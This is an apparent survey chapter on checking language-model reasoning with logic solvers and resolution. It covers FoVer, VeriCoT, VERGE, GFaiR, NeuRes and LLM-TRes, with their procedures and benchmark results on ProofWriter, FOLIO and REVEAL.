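### How Z3 tests the formulas

Z3 looks for truth values that satisfy all the variable-free formulas, rather than using resolution. Special procedures for equality and arithmetic rule out impossible combinations, such as x > 3 and x < 2 both being true. To use a "for every" premise, Z3 replaces the variables with terms from the problem and adds the resulting instances. In the dinner argument, it would replace the variables in the two general premises with ana. No truth values satisfy these instances, the facts about Ana, and ¬Soup(ana) together.

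This is closer to Davis and Putnam's 1960 procedure than to Robinson's, but Z3 chooses its instances more selectively than Davis and Putnam's procedure does. The test is still a refutation. Z3 returns "unsat" if the formulas contradict each other and "sat" if it finds a situation that makes them all true. It can also return "unknown" or run out of time. *ExVerus* (2026) calls SMT solving with quantifiers inherently incomplete, so Z3 may miss a contradiction.

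### The verification procedure

FoVer runs these steps:

1. Test whether the claims are consistent. If they contradict each other, stop with an error.
2. Add the definitions. If this causes a contradiction, ask Z3 for an *unsat core*, a group of formulas that already contradict each other, and drop every definition in it.
3. Add the common knowledge, if the user has switched this option on. If the result is contradictory, stop with an error.
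4. Stop with an error if a conclusion also appears among the definitions or the common knowledge, or if the model has written it as simply "True" or "False".
5. Test the premises together with the conclusion.
6. Test the premises together with the negation of the conclusion.

Step 2 can drop more than it needs to, which may lose a proof. If two definitions contradict each other, both are in the core, so the step drops both, although dropping one would be enough. Step 4 guards against a model that assumes what it should prove. Pei and colleagues found no case of this in their experiments. However, the step only looks for the conclusion itself, so it would miss a different assumption that immediately implies the conclusion.

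The last two steps determine the verdict:

| Premises with the conclusion | Premises with its negation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | True |
| unsat | sat | False |
| sat | sat | Uncertain |
| sat | unknown | True or Uncertain |
| unknown | sat | False or Uncertain |
| unknown | unknown | nothing |

The two tests can't both return "unsat", because the premises have already passed a consistency test. For the same reason, a single "unsat" settles the verdict even if the other test returns "unknown".

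Two "sat" results are better evidence for Uncertain than two failed searches by Prover9, because each "sat" means that Z3 has found a model for that test. "Unknown" means that the solver could not decide. This happened in about 1% of cases, and the program then timed out. Pei and colleagues counted every function that failed to run as a wrong answer.

### Results on ProofWriter and FOLIO

Before trying FoVer on real model output, Pei and colleagues tested it on 200 ProofWriter problems, about two-thirds of which need five-step proofs, and on all 203 FOLIO validation problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

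| Dataset and model | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | FoVer | FoVer with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, GPT-4o | 43.5 | 37.0 | 95.5 | 89.5 |
| ProofWriter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 43.5 | 94.0 | 91.0 |
| FOLIO, GPT-4o | 72.4 | 62.1 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| FOLIO, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.4 | 54.7 | 71.9 | 75.9 |

FoVer's answers on ProofWriter were even better than these figures suggest. Whenever the code ran and the answer differed from the official label, the label was Unknown and FoVer had proved or disproved the claim. Pei and colleagues examined some earlier cases of this kind by hand and found that FoVer was right. The program that generated ProofWriter applied rules only forwards, so it could not conclude from "if something is cold then it is rough" and "the cow is not rough" that the cow is not cold.

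The researchers then tested all 10 to 20 questions about each set of rules. With GPT-4o and no common knowledge, FoVer matched every label for only 79.7% of the sets that ran. In the rest, it classified as true or false at least one claim that the dataset labels Unknown.

None of the differences between FoVer and chain of thought on FOLIO was statistically significant. With the general prompt, only 77.8% of GPT-4o's functions ran. The rest failed mostly because FOLIO uses the same predicate for different types of thing, such as "located in" for both a book in a library and a city in a country. Adding an example with an instruction to use a single type raised the share that ran to 96.1%. Accuracy among those functions fell from 79.7% to 73.3%, and FoVer answered Uncertain more often, but its overall score rose by eight points.

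### Results on real chains of thought

Jacovi and colleagues built the REVEAL dataset to test programs that check reasoning. Three older models, Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2, wrote its 1,002 chain-of-thought answers to 704 questions. Five annotators marked each step as a factual statement, a logical inference, or both. They compared factual statements with paragraphs from Wikipedia. For inferences, they judged whether each followed from the question and the earlier steps, assuming all the stated facts were true.

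The annotators judged 1,063 of the 1,250 logical steps correct, but only 200 of the answers correct in every respect. Although Jacovi and colleagues had trained them in three pilot rounds, the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on logical steps was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers moved the 18% of answers with the least agreement to a separate set.

Pei and colleagues took 120 answers from each of two parts of REVEAL, MuSiQue and StrategyQA, and used only the labels for logic. MuSiQue questions require two steps to find a name or other specific fact, and StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers that depend on unstated knowledge. They compared FoVer with the same model judging the argument directly.

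| Questions and model | Direct judgement | FoVer | FoVer with common knowledge | Code that ran (with common knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 55.0% | 70.0% | 74.2% | 80.8% |
| MuSiQue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 92.5% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% | 71.7% |
| StrategyQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 82.5% |

FoVer gained 19 points with GPT-4o on MuSiQue and lost 20 on StrategyQA. Pei and colleagues attribute the loss to code that didn't run, which was more common on StrategyQA because its language is more abstract and ambiguous. For instance, the phrase "longer than every number discovered in Pi" in one answer could mean several things. When the code did run, 82.6% of FoVer's verdicts with GPT-4o were correct, slightly above the 79.2% for direct judgement, but the arguments whose code ran were probably the clearer ones.

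A practical system could use the model's direct judgement whenever the code fails. If that judgement were as accurate on those cases as on the whole set, the system would score about 82% on StrategyQA with either model.

Where FoVer did better, it was because it accepted more of the correct arguments. Models judging directly often rejected valid arguments, sometimes because they were too cautious and sometimes because they mistook a false premise for a bad inference.

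### Does common knowledge fill a gap or excuse a bad argument?

Adding the right premise can make any argument valid. Suppose someone writes "Ana was a guest, so she ordered soup". If the model adds that all guests ordered soup, Z3 will confirm the conclusion. FoVer would accept the addition, because it is consistent with the claim and isn't identical to the conclusion. Logically, it is no different from the harmless addition that Harry is a person, but readers would accept the fact about Harry without being told.

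The results suggest that most of the additions were harmless. On StrategyQA with GPT-4o, adding common knowledge raised accuracy from 67.8% to 82.6% among the arguments that ran. REVEAL's annotators could fill gaps with their own background knowledge, so the additions brought FoVer's judgements closer to theirs. But accuracy counts both good arguments accepted and bad ones rejected, so it could rise even if FoVer accepted more of the bad ones.

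Adding common knowledge sometimes helps even when a problem is supposed to be complete. One FOLIO problem includes Customer(Lily) in its official formulas, although no English premise mentions that Lily is a customer. But ProofWriter's made-up rules often conflict with real-world facts. Adding those facts caused contradictions, and the share of GPT-4o's functions that ran fell from 97% to 91%.

*VERUS-LM* (2025) also prompts the model to include implicit knowledge, and treats a contradiction as a translation error for the model to correct. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that links each formal rule to a passage in the source and flags any rule without support there. That prevents the model from inventing a premise about soup, but it would also flag the missing fact about Harry. A third option is to allow additions and show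 them to the user.

### VeriCoT: checking one step at a time

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each step of a chain of thought and lists the premises it needs. It keeps a growing set of accepted formulas, and for each new step it does the following:

1. A language model translates the step, using the existing predicates and names where possible and declaring new ones where necessary. If this fails repeatedly, the step is *untranslatable*.
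2. If Z3 shows that the accepted formulas contradict the step, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. If the accepted formulas entail the step, it joins them.
4. Otherwise, the model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with the accepted formulas and repeats the entailment test. If the step still doesn't follow, it is *ungrounded*.

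Reusing predicates helps to avoid the problem LINC had when GPT-3.5 wrote FourSides in one premise and FourSided in another.

In one example, the question is whether Charlie, whose birth year is 2005 and who lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. A document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The chain of thought has four steps:

| Step | Premise that supports it |
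|---|---|
| Charlie's birth year is 2005, and he lives with his parent Bob | the same facts, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year (common sense) |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies (document) |
| Charlie qualifies | none needed |

Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, VeriCoT would report a contradiction. Under their formulas, it should instead report the step as ungrounded, because an age of 14 satisfies both limits.

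Added knowledge can also expose an error. A chain of thought about drug delivery contained the claim that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and the conclusion that large therapeutic molecules could pass through them. The model added the common-sense premise that large therapeutic molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 found the contradiction.

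The researchers tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax-law questions (SARA). A chain of reasoning passes only if every step passes.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed without added premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Chains that passed with added premises | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct final answers among the latter | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
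| Correct final answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

Almost every pass therefore depended on premises the model supplied. On ProofWriter, passing was a strong sign that the final answer was correct. On the other two datasets, only about 86 and 56 chains passed, so chance could account for their higher accuracy. Failing was a weak sign of error, since about four-fifths of the failed chains on BioASQ and SARA still had correct final answers, and most failures were ungrounded steps.

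A language model also evaluated the added premises. It rated 87% to 96% of those attributed to a text as supported by the source, and 84% to 93% of those from common sense as acceptable. These are one model's ratings of another's premises, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the premises or the translations are correct.

When the researchers showed Claude the errors and had it revise its reasoning, the pass rates rose to 60.6%, 36.9% and 23.0%. Final-answer accuracy changed by about two points or less, and fell on two of the three datasets. Some revisions removed a real mistake. In one ProofWriter problem, Claude deleted the unsupported remark that no animal ate another except the mouse, which ate the tiger. But in a tax problem, it deleted a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT couldn't express as a formula. A higher pass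 rate can therefore mean that the reasoning is easier to translate into formulas but no better.

VeriCoT adds even an ungrounded step to the accepted formulas and continues, so later steps may pass only because of that step. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes a system that instead goes back at the first failed step to keep the error from spreading. *VeryTrace* (2026) introduces a formal language for reasoning steps in any subject, so that a program can check as many of them as possible.

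### VERGE: sending some claims to a solver and others to judges

Claims such as "the painting is beautiful" are hard to translate into logic, so *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims and sorts them by type. Z3 tests mathematical, logical and temporal claims. A panel of language-model judges votes on claims that are vague, concern probabilities or rely on common sense, and on any that Z3 fails to process.

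For each claim that goes to Z3, the model writes three translations. Z3 compares them in pairs by looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false, and VERGE accepts a translation if most of the three are equivalent. It then runs the two-sided test and labels a claim "Possible" if the context neither entails nor contradicts it. It uses "Unknown" only for timeouts and errors.

To keep the tests decidable, VERGE replaces "for every" statements, where possible, with their instances for the people and things named in the problem. This can change the meaning. If the text names only Ana and Ben, "everyone ordered soup" becomes "Ana and Ben ordered soup", which may be provable even if there were other guests.

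If a claim contradicts the context, or several claims contradict each other, VERGE identifies a small set of claims whose removal would restore consistency. It starts with the claims to which it assigns the highest confidence, adds the others one at a time, and sets aside any that cause a contradiction. The model then uses this feedback to revise its answer. In one example, the rules of the problem imply that nobody who drinks wine likes fish, and a party guest called Alan likes fish. The model first answered that Alan drinks wine, then corrected this to beer after the feedback.

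Singh and colleagues report large gains over chain of thought, but some of their baselines are surprisingly weak. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 32% on FOLIO with chain of thought, about as much as guessing among three answers would give. Comparing the full system with reduced versions shows more clearly what the solver contributes. These are the results with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Dataset | Full system | Judges only | Solver for every claim |
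|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 84.7% | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| ProofWriter | 89.9% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 91.0% | 70.2% | 90.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many subjects) | 30.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% |

The solver mattered most on the logic puzzles and least on FOLIO. GPT-OSS-20B scored 89.2% on FOLIO with VERGE, more than the larger model, although only about 30% of its formulas were syntactically valid. Much of its gain probably came from the judges, since they were a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

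VERGE can also accept an answer without formally proving any of its claims. It gives each claim a score of 1.0 if Z3 proves it and 0.9 if the judges support it, and the threshold for the whole answer is 0.75. Singh and colleagues warn that users may not notice the difference between the two kinds of support.

They also warn of "verified hallucinations", where Z3 correctly proves a formula that misrepresents the original claim. Comparing three translations doesn't help if all three contain the same mistake. VERGE also has the model translate formulas back into English, but Clark and Katz (2026) point out in *FOL-Proof* that a systematic error can survive translation in both directions.

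## GFaiR: resolution steps carried out in English

VERGE, FoVer and LINC all translate English into formulas, and a bad translation can make the verdict wrong. *Towards Generalizable and Faithful Logic Reasoning over Natural Language via Resolution Refutation* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes GFaiR, which uses no formulas when it runs. Trained neural networks rewrite the premises as clause-like English sentences, choose two, and write the resolvent as another English sentence.

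### Conclusions that rule chaining misses

Earlier systems that reasoned in English mostly chained rules. In *forward chaining*, a program starts from the facts, applies any rule whose conditions it has established, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats. In *backward chaining*, the program starts from the claim it is trying to prove, looks for a rule that would establish that claim, and tries to establish the rule's conditions.

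Suppose that round, kind people are rough, that everyone is round, and that nobody is rough. Then Bob is not kind, because otherwise he would be rough. Forward chaining can't apply the rule because it has not established that Bob is kind, and backward chaining finds no rule that concludes someone is not kind, so both answer Unknown.

Chaining programs also miss arguments by cases. If kind people are rough, and people who are not kind are rough too, then Bob is rough. But a chaining program can't use either rule until it has established whether Bob is kind. Resolution handles both arguments because a clause has no fixed direction from condition to conclusion.

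Sun and colleagues compared GFaiR with three systems that chain rules in English:

- FaiRR, from Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, chains forward. One network picks a rule, another picks facts to go with it, and a third writes the conclusion. At the end, a program looks for the text of the claim or its negation among the conclusions, and answers Unknown if it finds neither.
- NLProofS, from Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, also works forward, but a separate network scores the validity of each step. A proof gets the score of its weakest step. The system tries to prove both the claim and its negation, and a simple classifier picks the verdict from the two scores.
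- IBR, from Qu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning*, predicts the answer first and then builds a proof backward from the question, so the proof has no influence on the answer.

### Five trained parts

GFaiR has five parts, which work in this order:

1. The *converter* writes the negation of the claim and puts every sentence into a form like a clause. For example, "Round, kind people are rough" becomes "Everyone is not kind or not round or rough". It also imitates the Skolem step for sentences that say something exists.
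2. The *first selector* reads all the statements and picks one.
3. The *second selector* reads them again, with the chosen statement at the front, and proposes a partner for it.
4. The *verifier* judges whether the two statements can be resolved. It represents each as a list of numbers and computes how similar the lists are, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the result is 0 or less, the second selector has to propose another partner.
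5. The *composer* sees only the chosen pair and writes the resolvent.

The training data came from exact provers. The problems were synthetic, so a program could turn their sentences into formulas by matching fixed patterns. Prover9 or a prover from a Stanford course then found refutations, and templates turned each step back into English. The selectors learned from each step which pair to choose, and the composer learned what to write. The verifier learned to give high similarity to pairs whose formulas can be resolved and low similarity to others.

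In the tests on true, false or unknown claims, fixed rules replaced the first selector. Sun and colleagues combined the set-of-support strategy with linear resolution, so every search started from the added claim or its negation and continued from the latest conclusion. The networks only had to choose the other statement for each resolution step. GFaiR kept the two most promising derivations at each stage, or five in one test.

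To prove that Bob is not kind, GFaiR adds "Bob is kind" to the premises:

| Current statement | Partner | Composer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is kind | Everyone is not kind or not round or rough | Bob is not round or rough |
| Bob is not round or rough | Everyone is not rough | Bob is not round |
| Bob is not round | Everyone is round | empty string |

The empty string plays the role of the empty clause, so deriving it shows that the claim is true. The intermediate sentences are harder to read correctly than formulas. "Bob is not round or rough" has to mean that either he is not round or he is rough, although many readers would take it to mean he is neither. "Everyone is not rough" has to mean that nobody is rough. The networks learn these readings from the templates.

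### How GFaiR reaches a verdict

GFaiR runs the two-sided test, in which a contradiction with the negated claim proves the claim. If neither search reports a contradiction, the answer is Unknown. The paper's background section reverses the proof rule in one place, inferring that the claim is true if the negated claim leads to *no* contradiction, but the worked example about Bob follows the correct rule.

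A search ends without a contradiction when no partner passes the verifier or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. GFaiR treats both cases as if there were no contradiction to find. As with LINC, an answer of Unknown may therefore mean only that the search failed.

Sometimes both searches report a contradiction. The premises in these datasets are consistent, so at least one of the derivations must contain a mistake. GFaiR chooses between the verdicts by comparing the number of steps in each derivation, presumably favouring the shorter one, and doesn't look for the mistake.

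### RuleTaker and its harder version

The test problems are derived from RuleTaker, a collection of synthetic facts and rules in simple English. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained language models to answer its questions directly. The models reached 99% accuracy, and more than 95% on questions that needed longer chains of rules than any in training.

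Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, showed that most of these problems are easy. Z3 could solve at least half of them without guessing any truth values. Richardson and Sabharwal created harder ones from random sets of clauses, which are usually satisfiable when there are few clauses per variable and usually contradictory when there are many. In a narrow range between the two, about half the sets are contradictory, and it is difficult to guess which from surface features. They generated problems from this range and wrote them in RuleTaker's English. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the original problems, scored 98.7% on those but 59.6% on the new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

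These problems were hard for language models at the time, but they have only five to seven variables. A program given the formulas can try every combination of true and false, since there are at most 128.

The hard set contained only true and false claims, so Sun and colleagues added Unknown problems of the same kind to balance the three labels.

### Results

Sun and colleagues trained every system in the table on easy RuleTaker problems, with proofs of up to three steps, and tested it on easy and hard ones. They measured *label accuracy* (the share of correct verdicts) and *full accuracy*, which also requires a valid proof. A proof is valid if the formula for each conclusion follows from the formulas for the statements used. An Unknown answer needs no proof, so a correct one counts toward both measures.

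| System | Easy, label | Easy, full | Hard, label | Hard, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (direct answer) | 98.9% | – | 59.7% | – |
| IBR | 98.9% | 98.1% | 59.7% | 29.6% |
| FaiRR | 99.0% | 98.4% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| NLProofS | 99.3% | 99.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| GFaiR | 98.1% | 98.0% | 73.9% | 71.7% |

GFaiR did slightly worse than the other stepwise systems on the easy problems but beat the forward-chaining systems by more than 30 points on the hard ones. FaiRR and NLProofS answered Unknown far too often. On the original hard set, which has no Unknown problems, they got about 14% of the labels right, while GFaiR got 68.5%.

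IBR takes its answers from a RoBERTa-type classifier, so its label accuracy on hard problems is the same as RoBERTa's, but it could support only about half of its correct answers with a valid proof. GFaiR's label accuracy is about two points higher than its accuracy when a valid proof is also required.

Training on hard problems barely changed the forward-chaining systems' scores, which stayed at about 40%. This supports the view that their logic limited them. GFaiR rose to 92.2% on both measures. But RoBERTa, which answers directly, also rose to 89.3%, so much of GFaiR's earlier lead over it in label accuracy came from handling unfamiliar problems better. GFaiR also has the advantage of supplying a proof.

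GFaiR also did better on long proofs. The next test used problems with proofs of up to five steps, although the systems had trained on proofs of at most three steps. The table gives label accuracy.

| Steps in the shortest forward proof | FaiRR | NLProofS | GFaiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.1% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 88.8% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 69.6% | 94.2% |
| no proof (Unknown) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.2% |

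Forward chaining can solve all the problems in the first three rows, so stronger logic can't explain this lead. A more likely reason is that GFaiR always works from the claim. Sanyal and colleagues had found that FaiRR's errors on longer proofs came mainly from its rule selector, which tended to stop too early.

Sun and colleagues added GFaiR's verifier to FaiRR to separate the effect of resolution from that of the verifier. FaiRR's label accuracy on the balanced hard set rose by only 0.4 points, to 41.5%. They also replaced GFaiR's verifier with NLProofS's, which lowered label accuracy from 73.9% to 72.4% and full accuracy from 71.7% to 68.6%. Nearly all of the gain over FaiRR therefore came from resolution.

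In a further, less convincing test, GFaiR had to decide whether larger sets of rules contradict each other. It matched or beat a directly trained T5 model at every size, scoring 91.3% against 77.4% on the largest problems. But Richardson and Sabharwal had published results for their own T5 model on the same two collections, and these are higher than GFaiR's in seven of the eight size groups. GFaiR's lead may therefore depend on how Sun and colleagues trained their T5 baseline.

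### Completeness when networks take the steps

The refutation completeness of resolution depends on exact steps and a fair search. GFaiR guarantees neither, although Sun and colleagues present it as a way to overcome the incompleteness of rule chaining. Its verifier may reject a pair that the proof needs. Linear resolution sometimes has to go back and try another partner, but GFaiR keeps only a few derivations at each stage and stops at the step limit. Completeness is therefore a property of the method that the networks imitate, and GFaiR's 68.5% on true and false claims measures how well they imitate it.

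Loss of soundness is more serious. If the composer writes "Bob is not round" instead of "Bob is not round or rough", the new sentence is stronger than the premises allow and may lead to a false contradiction. The verifier can't catch this error because it checks the pair before the composer writes the sentence.

GFaiR sometimes finds a contradiction that doesn't exist. In the test with longer proofs, this led it to give a definite answer to 3.8% of the Unknown problems. Its scores on the two hard sets suggest a rate of about 15% there. Prover9 would not make this mistake if given correct formulas.

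To measure full accuracy, Sun and colleagues checked GFaiR's steps with exact code. This was possible because fixed patterns can translate synthetic sentences into formulas. Applying the same check to ordinary prose would bring back the translation problem that GFaiR avoids.

### Learning to choose steps, with exact code to carry them out

NeuRes, which Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) present in *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*, leaves less to the network. The network chooses two clauses, and ordinary code computes the resolvent. One version blocks every pair that can't be resolved. While choosing clauses, the network also proposes truth values for all the variables, and the program tests whether they satisfy the clauses. The system therefore supports a verdict of "contradictory" with a refutation and a verdict of "satisfiable" with a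 satisfying assignment. As with the networks that select clauses for Vampire, a bad choice can't produce a false proof.

NeuRes learned from a solver's resolution proofs. Whenever it found a shorter proof, that proof replaced the solver's in the training data, which reduced the total size of the proofs by about 32%. NeuRes handles only formulas without quantifiers, so it doesn't need unification, and it doesn't take English as input.

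First-order proofs could supply similar training data. In *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) ran the prover E on mathematical axioms from TPTP and recorded which clauses produced each new one. In one task, a language model receives the clauses of a proof in random order and must name the two parents of each derived clause. Vampire then checks whether each proposed step is valid. GPT-5 struggled at low reasoning effort, but at high effort it correctly rebuilt all nine steps of a proof in topology. Quesnel and Sileo used the problems only for testing and left training on them to future work.

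Two training methods from 2026 use formal checks but don't require resolution steps. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, by Zhang, Mao and colleagues, describes PROOF-R1, which trains a language model by rewarding valid steps. For each step, the model names the statements it uses, the rule and the conclusion. An SMT solver tests those statements together with the negated conclusion, and later steps may use the conclusion only if the solver finds a contradiction. Only the steps that support a correct final answer get credit for it.

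The difference between label and full accuracy appears here too. After this training, the model Qwen3-8B answered 92.6% of hard problems from the ProverQA dataset correctly. When Zhang and colleagues left out the solver's checks, it still answered 90.3% correctly, but the rate at which its steps passed the checks of logic and rule use fell from 90.2% to 57.7%. These problems include formulas for all the premises, so the model doesn't have to translate them.

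*VeriLogic* (2026) describes a method that builds the two-sided test into training. The model reasons separately towards a positive answer, a negative answer and Unknown. The goal on the positive path is to prove the claim in Lean, and the goal on the negative path is to prove its negation.

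## LLM-TRes: letting a language model say which statements conflict

GFaiR's neural networks carry out whole resolution steps, so any part of a step can contain a mistake. *Verifiable, Debuggable, and Repairable Commonsense Logical Reasoning via LLM-based Theory Resolution* (Toroghi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM-TRes, which carries out the steps with ordinary code. During the search, a language model judges only whether one English phrase implies another.

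Suppose someone asks for a seafood recipe, and one option is a catfish stew. A prover has the fact Catfish(stew) and, from the negated request, the literal ¬Seafood(stew). It can't cancel the two literals because their predicates differ, and it lacks the premise that catfish is seafood. FoVer has a language model write such common knowledge before the solver starts, but it is hard to anticipate every fact a proof might need. LLM-TRes instead uses a language model during the search to judge whether the two literals at hand conflict.

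### Theory resolution

The idea is much older than language models. Stickel (1983), in *Theory Resolution*, proposed taking some premises out of the list of clauses and giving them to a separate, specialised reasoner. When this reasoner finds that two literals can't both be true, the prover may cancel them. For example, if the reasoner has the premise that every man is a person, the prover can cancel Man(john) against ¬Person(w) by substituting john for w. In general, the prover infers C ∨ D from A(x) ∨ C and ¬B(x) ∨ D whenever everything that is A is also B. Baumgartner, Furbach and Petermann, in *A Unified Approach to Theory Reasoning*, call literals like A(x) and ¬B(x) "semantically complementary".

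The direction of the implication matters. Person(mary) follows from Man(mary), but ¬Person(mary) does not follow from ¬Man(mary).

Stickel wanted theory resolution to shorten the search for a proof. For example, a reasoner built for orderings avoids the endless inferences that resolution can draw from premises about order. *Automated Deduction By Theory Resolution* (Stickel, 1985) shows the method's effectiveness on Schubert's Steamroller, a standard puzzle for provers.

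*Total* theory resolution needs a reasoner that can recognise every contradictory set of clauses in its own vocabulary. *Partial* theory resolution only needs one that can tell whether two literals conflict, possibly under a condition. For example, Before(ana, ben) conflicts with ¬Before(ana, carl) if Ben comes before Carl, so the resolvent gains the literal ¬Before(ben, carl). LLM-TRes uses the simplest case, with two literals and no condition.

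Stickel proved that both forms are sound and complete if the specialised reasoner is correct. SMT solvers such as Z3 divide the work similarly. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) describes a system that adds a language model to Z3. Z3 proposes truth values, and the language model tries to write text that fits them.

### How LLM-TRes searches for a proof

GPT-3.5 Turbo first converts the English sentences into clauses whose predicates are English phrases. The specialised reasoner, BART, then estimates the probability that one phrase implies another. BART is a small language model with 406 million parameters, trained on pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second. From "kick to it"(x) and ¬"spicy"(x) ∨ Q(x), LLM-TRes can infer Q(x), and the step's score is the probability that having a kick implies being spicy. A step that cancels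 identical predicates gets a score of 1.

The search keeps a queue of clauses, each with a score and a length:

1. Put the negated query in the queue, with score 1 and length 0.
2. Take the clause with the highest score, or the one with the shorter derivation if scores are equal. If it is the empty clause, record a proof and take the next clause.
3. Find the b clauses in the *knowledge base*, the stored facts and rules, that are closest in meaning to the current clause. To do this, the program turns each clause into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and compares the lists.
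4. Resolve the current clause with each of these. Multiply its score by the score of the step, add one to its length, and put the result in the queue.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of proofs or rounds.

A proof whose steps score p₁, p₂, …, pₙ has the score p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Since no factor is above 1, a score can never rise during a derivation. The first empty clause to leave the queue therefore has the highest score of any proof this search could find.

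The search can't find every proof. Each step has to use a clause from the knowledge base, so this is a kind of input resolution, which is incomplete when the clauses aren't all Horn clauses. The limit of b candidates may also exclude a clause that the proof needs.

Multiplying scores penalizes long proofs. Ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60, slightly less than the 0.61 from three steps at 0.85. *NLProlog* (2019) describes an earlier system that also lets different predicates match if they are similar enough. According to *NELLIE* (2022), that system gives a proof the score of its weakest step, so the ten-step proof would score higher, at 0.95 against 0.85. The product would be the probability that all the steps are right if BART's probabilities were accurate and its mistakes were independent, but neither is a safe assumption.

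### Repairing a wrong score

Toroghi and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between garlic shrimp and catfish stew. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. For each recipe, the negated request is that the recipe is not seafood or has no kick. For the stew, this is ¬Seafood(stew) ∨ ¬Kick(stew). BART wrongly gives "catfish" a low probability of implying "seafood".

| Recipe | Step that cancels ¬Seafood | Step that cancels ¬Kick | Proof score |
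|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic shrimp | "shrimp", 0.98 | "garlic", 0.40 | 0.392 |
| Cajun catfish stew | "catfish", 0.20 | "Cajun", 0.90 | 0.18 |

The system recommends the shrimp. A user who reads the proof for the stew can see that the catfish step is at fault, and can add a *repair axiom*, the rule ¬Catfish(y) ∨ Seafood(y). The stew then has a new proof:

- ¬Catfish(stew) ∨ ¬Kick(stew), by the new rule, with score 1
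- ¬Kick(stew), by Catfish(stew), with score 1
- empty clause, by Cajun(stew), with score 0.90

The stew now beats the shrimp by 0.90 to 0.392. The rule stays in the knowledge base, so it also helps with later requests.

Toroghi and colleagues prove that a repair of this kind always takes precedence over the step it replaces. Let p be BART's score for the flawed step and R the product of the other scores in the proof. The old proof scores p × R and the repaired one scores 1 × R, which is larger if p is below 1. The argument assumes that a user-written rule counts as certain, that BART never gives a probability of exactly 1, and that the rest of the proof stays the same. It also requires R to be above zero and the new rule to be among the b candidates when the search needs it.

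The theorem compares two versions of one proof, so it doesn't guarantee that the right answer will rank first. If BART had scored "Cajun" at 0.30 for having a kick, the repaired proof would score 0.30 and the shrimp would still rank higher. The user would have to repair that step too. Toroghi and colleagues acknowledge that finding the wrong step takes expert judgement.

A repair axiom also doesn't help when a score is too high, for example if BART gives a high score to the claim that cuttlefish are fish. *LLM-Based Typed Hyperresolution for Commonsense Reasoning with Knowledge Bases* (Toroghi, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, LLM-TH, that lets the user forbid an implication. The forbidden step scores 0, and so does every proof that contains it. A proof that reaches the same conclusion through other phrases keeps its score.

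### Answering by comparing scores

For a multiple-choice question, LLM-TRes chooses the option with the highest-scoring proof. In one example, a crowd has intensified, and the question is whether a father then gave his son money or grabbed his hand. Both proofs use the same rules: an intense crowd makes a son hard to find, and a father keeps an eye on a son who is hard to find. They differ only in the step that links keeping an eye on the son to the father's action. The proof for grabbing his hand scored 0.883, and the proof for giving him money scored 0.005.

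For a yes-or-no question, LLM-TRes searches for proofs of the claim and its negation, as in the two-sided test, and answers according to which proof scores higher. One test question asks whether x is imaginary. The rules state that Mersenne primes are prime numbers, primes are natural numbers, natural numbers are integers, integers are real numbers, real numbers are not imaginary, and complex numbers are imaginary. The only fact given is that x is a Mersenne prime. LLM-TRes proved that x is not imaginary in six exact steps, with a score of 1, and answered False.

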